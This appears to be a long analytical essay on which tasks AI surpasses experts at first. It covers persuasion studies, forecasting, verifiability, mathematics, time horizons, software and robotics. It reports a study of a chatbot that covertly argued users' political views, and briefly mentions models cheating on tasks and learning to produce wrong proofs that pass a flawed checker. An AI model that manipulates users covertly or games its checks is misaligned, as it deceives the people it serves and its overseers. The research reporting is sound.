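Hackenburg and colleagues worked hard to recruit and motivate strong opponents for the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

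No individual did better than the AI either. The team estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and the best person reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI also led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second.

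The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

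### What slowing the AI down revealed

The second experiment also included a version of the AI that had to write at human speed. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. The slowed version waited about 92 seconds before each message and averaged 55 words per message.

Its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under 2 points either way.

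Even at human speed, the AI matched debaters who had years of competitive experience and about 16 hours of paid preparation, presumably because of what it learned from text and later training. Its lead over them came from being able to say more in the same time. So AI has exceeded expert persuaders in typed conversation without a speed limit, but has only matched the best-prepared ones with a limit. The date for StarCraft II similarly depends on whether the AI's speed is limited.

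The extra words probably helped because they contained more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero. Slowing the AI down also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Those ratings fell by nearly twice as much as ratings of how understood participants felt.

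The number of claims, true or false, predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims alone. Training a model on people's reactions would therefore do little to make it accurate unless its developers also rewarded accuracy.

The explanation has some gaps. The experiment changed message length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects, and it didn't randomly assign the number of claims. People also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them more than a real online conversation would. In speech, the AI could not deliver 300 words in a second, so its lead might shrink. The persuaders were all strangers to the participants, who may find a friend or a doctor more convincing.

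The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### A conversation is not a campaign

An AI that persuades people in a 14-minute conversation may not be able to change opinions over months of ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by recruiting 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot built for the study. People had four weeks to get used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but raised the subject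 only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Estimated change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

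The 1-point estimate is small enough that the true effect on support could be zero, although the researchers found a slight effect on their fuller measure of opinion.

Part of the trouble was that many users never saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the users it was supposed to persuade had not seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never saw an argument. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, whereas abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

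But the rarity of covert arguments explains only some of the difference. Among people who received at least one, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert passages had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the quantity of information.

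The comparison is also less even than it looks because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the full sample, although these users may have differed in other ways. The 21-point change would probably have faded too, judging by the drop in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

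The covert chatbot couldn't simply argue more often or more forcefully, because that would have been easier to notice. Users already rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Conversations also provide faster and clearer feedback than campaigns. In a conversation, the other person answers every message, so the persuader can see which objections remain and adapt. A campaign's success becomes clear only after months, when many other things have also influenced people's opinions. Models' training data contains many arguments, but probably few records that connect months of messages to changes in each recipient's views.

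Velez and colleagues didn't test human campaigners, so their experiment can't show whether AI has exceeded expert campaigners. They compare the covert effect with that of campaign advertisements, which is also small. AI could be better than professionals at running campaigns and still achieve little if the main obstacle is getting people's attention. A company could also try methods the experiment didn't include, such as training a model specifically to persuade, which the researchers note can make it more effective.

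### Forecasting world events

Forecasting elections, wars and interest rates, by contrast, has a clear score but very slow feedback, since results may take months to arrive. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

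Forecasting scores are also noisy. Suppose an event has a true probability of 56%, and one forecaster says 56% while another says 50%. The better forecaster is ahead by only 0.0036 points per question on average, while luck moves the difference by about 0.06 either way. It would take around 1,100 such questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. A tournament with 50 questions is therefore too small to show whether AI or people forecast better when the two are close.

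AI has nevertheless improved quickly. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best models trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, by 0.017 points on the institute's test, ForecastBench. That gap represented about a year of progress, and the trend suggested that models would close it in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

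Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market prices they can see. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked this in August and found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price it had received. The test may therefore be poor at showing independent judgement in anyone.

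Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots with current human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference almost certainly within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot in summer 2026. The teams were therefore close to tied, and there is no clear sign that AI has exceeded the best human forecasters.

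Speed seems to matter as much in forecasting as in persuasion. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read official election results in Amharic. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that forecasters often rely on judgement only because full research would take too long.

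Many systems also combine several attempts. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) built one in which a supervising agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event. The choice of attempts matters, though. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten did.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that both tasks depend heavily on chance, so human experts are already close to the limit.

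The forecasting results so far are consistent with this, but they would look the same if AI were about to pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* leans towards AI pulling ahead, at odds of about 70 to 30. It roughly estimates that the best possible AI might give a 54% to 62% chance to a future event that a good prediction market puts at 50%. The persuasion results are more direct evidence against a human ceiling, since AI shifted opinions by several points more than experts did. They don't test the prediction about persuading people to act against their interests, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is too small a sacrifice.

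Experts still lead on questions with worse feedback. A conditional question asks, for example, what will happen if a certain party wins an election. If that party loses, nobody can check the forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The researchers are now testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens instead.

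## Does cheap, fast checking predict better than size?

Conditional forecasts are a poor way to learn because most of them can never be checked. The main rival to action-space size as a predictor generalizes from this problem. It predicts that AI will surpass experts earliest where answers can be checked cheaply, quickly and reliably, however many possible answers there are.

### Wei's rule

Wei, an AI researcher, proposed the best-known version in 2025 and called it "verifier's law". Under this rule, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

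1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem, not just to pass or fail them.

Solving and checking can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. Anyone can invent a new diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests. The Protein Data Bank served as an answer key for AlphaFold, although laboratories had built it for other reasons.

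None of the five conditions concerns the number of choices. Wei's rule therefore conflicts with the small-before-large prediction, but it is consistent with most of the fast-before-slow prediction.

In *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that verifiability is now the best single predictor of which tasks AI will automate. In the 1980s, the best predictor was whether a programmer could write exact rules for the task. For a task to be verifiable in his sense, the learner must be able to practise it by starting again, making many attempts and receiving an automatic reward for each. Surgery on real patients fails the first condition because a surgeon can't restart an operation. If he is right, AI could be far better than people at formal subjects such as mathematics for several years while still being worse at most office jobs.

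Under Wei's rule, ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but nobody has a scale of verifiability on which to test this. The words "possible to solve" also make the rule hard to refute. For example, anyone can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but much of today's encryption depends on those factors being impractical to find. If AI never finds them, a defender of the rule can reply that the task was impossible. A forecaster can test only whether, of two otherwise similar tasks, AI surpasses experts sooner at the one that is easier to check.

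### How a checker helps a model learn

Suppose each of a model's attempts to prove a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. With a perfect checker, the model can keep trying until an attempt passes, and it has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000 attempts. Without a checker, picking one of those attempts at random gives a 0.1% chance of a correct proof.

The same checker can supply the reward in training. The model tries each of many problems several times, the checker grades the attempts, and training makes the steps in those that passed more likely. If this raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, rewards come ten times as often and learning speeds up.

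This calculation depends on how often the model's own attempts succeed, not on the number of possible proofs, and that success rate depends largely on the model's prior.

Checker errors do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose the checker passes every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. If half of the model's proofs are correct, 99% of the proofs that pass are correct. If only one in 1,000 is correct, about one in eleven of the proofs that pass is correct. Training would then reward roughly ten wrong proofs for each correct one, and the model would learn to produce wrong proofs that pass.

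Wei's main reason for the rule is that a good checker lets a network learn the most from each round of training. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the model passes about half the time. If the model passes once in 1,000 attempts, each result carries about 0.01 bits on average, because it is nearly always the expected failure. A graded score can carry much more. Most benchmarks don't grade individual solutions, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems has a similar effect.

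His favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. There are infinitely many ways to arrange them, but a program can measure any arrangement immediately. Because the aim is to solve this one problem, it does no harm if the system fits it too closely to work on new ones, which is usually a concern for developers.

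### Mathematics

Research mathematics provides the strongest evidence that fast checking predicts better than action-space size. A step in a proof can introduce any expression, so the action space is unlimited. For example, to prove that a number with some property exists, a mathematician may have to name one, and there are infinitely many to choose from. If we treat each token as an action, the action space is finite, but the search space is still unlimited because a proof can be any length.

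Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

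Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. So a person and an AI together, rather than an AI alone, surpassed every mathematician who had tried the problem.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, have also risen faster than expected. Benjamin Todd predicted that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, according to his *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

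Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. If Wei is right, AI should take longer to surpass mathematicians at choosing problems and inventing useful concepts than at proving theorems. Comparing when AI reaches each point would be a good test of his rule within a single field.

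Easy checking doesn't explain why these results came in 2026. Computers have been able to check formal proofs since the late 1960s, but for decades no program could write proofs of hard theorems. Writing such proofs required models with a strong prior, which they got partly from the huge written record of mathematics. Someone who thinks stored examples are the best predictor could therefore also cite this case as evidence.

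### How the earlier cases compare

| Task | Choices at each step | How someone can check an attempt | When AI matched or passed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 250 | By the rules, immediately | 2015–16 |
| Protein structure | Continuous | Against stored structures, immediately | 2018–20 |
| Stratego | 22 | By the rules, immediately | 2022–25 |
| Typed persuasion | 100,000 tokens | By asking people, after about 14 minutes | 2025 |
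| The Riemann hypothesis | Unlimited | With a proof checker, within a day | 2026, with human guidance |

Size predicts the order poorly here, since the task with the fewest choices came third. Quick, easy checking better explains why continuous or unlimited choices were not much of a barrier. But it can't explain why AI mastered Stratego so long after Go, because both games have exact rules and a clear result.

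Persuasion fits Wei's rule poorly. It falls short on objective truth, speed and low noise, yet AI surpassed expert persuaders a year before the Riemann proof. The dates aren't really comparable, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, while AI needed to beat the best persuaders by only a few points. Wei's rule also allows AI to master some tasks without easy checking, for example through imitation. A network that predicts people's ratings can serve as a checker, though a noisy one. So persuasion doesn't refute the rule, but a forecaster who relied on the rule alone would probably have expected AI to surpass expert persuaders late.

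### Time horizons in different domains

In July 2025 METR estimated AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, on nine existing benchmarks and self-driving. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of between 50 and more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold increase takes about two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind.

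METR notes that benchmark tasks, including the computer-use tasks, are nearly always cheap to run and score, so differences in checking can't explain much of the 40- to 100-fold gap. The comparison therefore gives little support to Wei's rule, though people often take it as support because software and mathematics are easy to check.

It is unclear whether action-space size explains the short horizons better. A standard high-definition screen has about 2 million pixels to click on, and in one computer-use benchmark's error analysis, inaccurate clicks were behind 75% of the failures examined. But models' horizons were about as short on another benchmark, WebArena, where they can read a web page as text and so don't need to aim at pixels. METR was unsure why.

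The estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and for some METR had only an overall score and had to infer how success falls as tasks get longer. Time horizons also depend on longer tasks being harder for AI. On questions about videos, video length made so little difference that METR left those benchmarks out of its main comparison.

### Large software projects

In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that need few new ideas, and where the AI can check its work easily and with few resources, than on METR's usual tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. He put the horizon for a 50% chance of success on these tasks at between a month and several years of human work. The horizon for a 90% chance was much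 shorter.

His explanation is that companies can use easy checks to reward models in training, and a model can use them again while working. It writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats. A bad decision then does limited damage, because the tests are likely to expose it. In two projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of it after he spent an hour or two writing instructions. The code was low quality, and the agents tended to stop too early.

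Greenblatt also describes tasks that a company can check during training but the AI can't easily check for itself. He thinks AI does much worse on these than on tasks it can check, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that nobody can easily check. If he is right, a forecaster needs to consider who can check the work and when they can do it.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that AI does well on these projects partly because they are easy to split up, so that even a large team of people who each knew little about the whole could make progress. Checkable projects are often easy to divide, so Greenblatt's examples can't separate this explanation from the one based on checking. The Riemann hypothesis fits the checking explanation better, since anyone can run a proof through Lean but nobody knew in advance how to divide the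 problem into manageable parts.

### A direct test that found little

If easy checking helps AI, models should do better on checkable tasks than one would expect from how long those tasks take people. An analysis in June 2026 tested this with METR's data on two models from Anthropic's Claude Opus series and two from OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

Another model, GPT-5.4, entered each task's computer environment, looked through the files and scored the task on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether the agent can check its exact score any number of times using few resources, whether it gets useful error messages, whether the task is similar to those in training, and whether the agent can succeed without new ideas.

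The analyst then compared each model's success rate with the rate that METR's time-horizon curve predicts. If the curve predicts that a model will succeed 60% of the time on a four-hour task and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is 20 percentage points easier for AI than its length suggests. A feature that helps predict AI success should be more common among tasks like this one.

The results showed almost no such pattern. The analyst had named three combinations of features in advance as the most promising, including one that combined easy checking with little need for new ideas. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what the analyst expected. Among the other features, only the ability to succeed with known approaches was significantly linked to AI success, and that link was barely significant on just one of three measures.

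The analyst still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the data were too limited to show why. Most of the tasks came from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program could score all of them. GPT-5.4's grades may have been wrong, and most features vary by degree, which a yes-or-no score can't capture. METR also gives models zero when they cheat, even on tasks they could have completed honestly, and its estimates of how long humans take are imperfect.

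The curve itself may have added error. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A curve that assumes a steady rise throughout will make some tasks look surprisingly easy or hard for reasons unrelated to checking.

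The limited range of tasks matters more for Wei's rule than for Greenblatt's account. A program could score every task, so the data included no tasks that were hard to check in training and couldn't be used to test whether checkable tasks are easier to train on. The data did include both tasks the agent could check while working and tasks it couldn't. Greenblatt expects this to make a large difference, so the result counts somewhat against him. He could reply that his evidence comes from projects lasting months, which give a model far more chances to find and fix its mistakes.

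### Is the evidence selected?

Wei supports his rule by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. He adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would have struggled to become popular. This weakens his argument because results almost entirely from easily checked tasks can't show that AI does worse on tasks that are hard to check.

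Suppose AI had mastered 40 of 50 skills that are easy to check and 40 of 50 that are hard to check. If researchers had built benchmarks for 45 of the easy-to-check skills and only five of the others, we would expect about 36 reported successes in the first group and four in the second. These counts would make it look as if easy checking helped AI succeed, even though AI had mastered 80% of each group.

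METR suspects a further bias, since researchers may choose benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. A benchmark's popularity can also cause progress, because companies train their models to do well on the tests that customers and journalists watch.

One remedy is to have people judge work that a program has already scored. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. AI agents often wrote code that worked but could not easily be used as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. It is therefore easy to check whether code passes its tests but harder to check whether the project should accept it. Verifiability, like the size of an action space, depends partly on how we describe the task.

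Real work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though estimates of the gap vary widely. Greenblatt put time horizons on typical internal tasks at a half to a third of those on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. For an 80% chance of success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on extrapolation and on a stricter success rate than Greenblatt used, so the two comparisons don't directly conflict. A gap of either size fits the idea that AI does better where checking is easy, but it could also arise because real work is longer, messier and less familiar to the models.

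### Several kinds of "hard to check"

*Benchmarking real work*, a critique of existing evaluations, calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. Clear goals can be hard to check for several reasons.

| Why checking is hard | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| It costs a lot | Training a large AI model to test a new design | Money, or small experiments that predict the result |
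| It takes a long time | Following people on a new diet | Records of past results |
| The results are noisy | Finding out whether a message changed opinions | Many repetitions |
| Judges disagree | Deciding which of two novels is better | Choosing whose judgement counts |
| The goal is unclear | Deciding what a product should do next | Working out the goal first |

AI may overcome these difficulties at very different speeds. A company can pay for expensive checks if the skill is valuable enough, so AI will probably master tasks whose only difficulty is expensive checking long before tasks on which judges disagree. Money can also reduce noise, since the average of 100 independent measurements has a tenth of the random error of one. Money helps less with a study that must follow people for ten years, unless someone has already collected the data.

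Calling a task "hard to check" therefore doesn't help a forecaster much. The label covers both predicting protein structures, where an archive solved the checking problem, and writing great novels, where even experts may never agree on which ones qualify.

### Tasks that become easier to check

Whether a task is checkable can also depend on how good the models are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on the same task, with three attempts each. The task was to reproduce a 2018 experiment on AI debate, in which two programs argue over a picture of a handwritten digit, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The programs take turns revealing pixels, and a small neural network picks the winner after seeing only six pixels.

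Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three succeeded. The researcher had listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, so the ability developed more gradually than complete successes alone would suggest. Some later failures were subtle. A few programs left out a minus sign on the lying side's turns, which made the two sides cooperate instead of compete.

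The earliest attempts were so poor that a check against the 14 requirements would have found little difference between them, so in 2023 reinforcement learning would have seemed unable to improve performance on the task. Rare successes cause the same problem. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the model makes eight attempts at each problem, more than 99% of problems produce no success to reward. If one attempt in ten succeeds, more than half of the problems produce at least one success.

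This is only one task, and the published experiment made it fairly easy to say what a correct program had to do. Nobody could list those requirements for a discovery no one has made yet. Still, this example shows a danger in using Wei's rule to forecast. If AI's progress makes tasks checkable, a forecaster who decides which tasks are checkable by looking at what AI can learn will always find that the rule works. A fair test requires rating how checkable the tasks are before AI improves at them.

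### Does progress spread to tasks that are hard to check?

Wei's rule concerns what AI can learn through direct training. If that training also improves skills that nobody can check easily, AI will exceed experts on checkable tasks only slightly earlier than on others. If it doesn't, experts could keep their advantage on hard-to-check tasks for many years. Karpathy doesn't count on much spillover. He thinks skills nobody can check have to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from whatever a network happens to generalise from its other training.

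One reason for doubt is how reinforcement learning improves language models. Much of the gain seems to come from models learning to reason for longer, and less from better answers of the same length. Longer reasoning takes more compute, but it lets a model try an idea, notice an error and start again. That should help most where errors are easy to notice, as in algebra or code, and less in choosing which research project to pursue. If this account is right, more training on checkable problems may do little for judgement in other fields.

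Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the opposite view. The company reports that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems that the company's engineers gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

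But open-ended problems aren't always hard to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible. Nobody knew in advance what the answer would look like, but it was easy to tell whether the crashes had stopped. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the figure depends on how well a model can recognise good work.

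Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more relevant. The company chose 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to then and asked for the next step. A version of Claude that could see how the session had turned out then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of around 8 points. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison favours the models, because it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, and their judgement seems to be improving.

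In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to their own evaluation, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. One round of rejections shows a gap, but does not show that it is growing.

METR's latest results also show a gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on a set of tasks that now includes longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than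 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Anthropic's curve and the growing gap could both be real. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving, but much more slowly than its general ability to do tasks. Suppose time horizons double every 4 months on tasks that are easy to check and every 10 months on those that aren't. Over 20 months, the first would grow 32-fold and the second fourfold. Both would grow exponentially, but the ratio between them would become eight times as large.

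To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to give the same hard-to-check tasks to several generations of models and have the same kind of experts judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly as models improve.

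## Why do physical tasks lag?

Robots are still far worse than people at household chores, even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean or a shirt is folded. Ease of checking therefore can't fully explain where AI exceeds people first. Another possible explanation is the rule of thumb that AI masters discrete tasks before continuous ones. A robot arm can turn each joint by any amount, so it always has infinitely many options.

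### Why infinitely many actions can be manageable

Suppose a car can steer anywhere from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, and each degree of error lowers the score by at most one point. If a learner tests 30 angles spaced two degrees apart, one of them will be within a degree of the best angle, and so within a point of the best score. Nearby angles have similar effects, so the learner can use each test to estimate the scores of angles it hasn't tried. If the car instead had a million unrelated buttons, the learner would find out nothing about the rest by testing 30 of them.

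The number of controls causes more trouble, since eight controls with 30 settings each can be combined in about 656 billion ways. Learning programs avoid testing them all by making small changes. In one common method, a neural network outputs a preferred value for every control, the program tries values slightly above and below these, and training shifts the preferred values towards those that scored better. Each attempt then provides some information about all the controls.

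This works less well when a small change has a large effect. A gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left may miss a cup. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an error of 0.003 radians, about a sixth of a degree, can move the ball's landing point by 10 centimetres.

### Racing in a game and in the air

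Car-racing games are a good test of the prediction because they have continuous controls but no robot to build or break. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) lists Gran Turismo among the games in which programs have outperformed people. Sony's program Sophy beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo players in 2021, two years after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions but a year before programs reached expert level at Stratego and Diplomacy, which both have discrete actions. Continuous controls therefore don't seem to have caused much delay.

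In drone racing, pilots steer a physical machine through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. They wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift, a program that controls a drone's total thrust and its rotation around three axes, all on continuous scales.

Swift raced three human champions in 2022. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second.

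If Swift and the pilots had been equally good, Swift would still have won at least 15 races about 21% of the time, so the number of wins is weak evidence that Swift was better. Its ten defeats are stronger evidence, because eight followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, and Swift was just slower in only two.

Swift had some advantages over the expert pilots. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with their 220, and had sensors that measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's. The pilots were also more robust. They could carry on after a crash, while Swift wasn't trained to recover from one and could fail if the lighting changed.

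Acting well on noisy information about a real drone was harder than handling its continuous controls. Kaufmann and colleagues found that traditional planning methods matched or beat Swift when they had simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, but their performance collapsed when those assumptions failed.

Swift's developers collected training data with a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with outside cameras. At a later race, in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, independent organisers banned such systems and allowed each AI drone only one camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in a knockout.

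The drone completed the two-lap course in as little as 16.56 seconds, while the human finalist took 20.74 seconds to win a semi-final. But the results show no finishing time for any of the three pilots in their races against the drone, or for the drone in the final, so reliability probably mattered as much as speed.

Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed in autonomous drone contests rose from 0.6 metres a second in 2016 to 9.2 in 2019. The Delft drone reached about 28 metres a second.

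### What simulators and clear scores contributed

Both drones learned mainly in simulation, where crashes do no damage and training can run far faster than real time. Racing also has a score that is easy to break into small rewards. Swift earned reward for moving towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view.

A program can learn habits that work only in the simulator, so the developers had to make the simulation realistic or varied enough for the program's skills to work on a real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone around the track, measured how its movements and sensor readings differed from the simulated ones, and trained Swift further with those differences included. Bahnam and colleagues instead varied the simulated drone's physical properties at random, often by 40% or 50%, so that the network learned to fly many variants of the drone.

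The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator left out errors in the drone's vision. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for training a skill but not for judging how safe the trained system is.

### Table tennis

Table tennis is harder to simulate than an empty racecourse because it involves an opponent and a ball that may carry heavy spin. *HITTER* (2025) notes that an earlier DeepMind robot had reached amateur level. In April 2025, Sony's robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo.

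A year later it was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of short matches, each the best of three games, between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's 5 | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | Yes | 50% |
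| Shiomi | Women's 32 | No | 75% on one day, 100% on another |
| Okano | Men's 179 | No | 100% |
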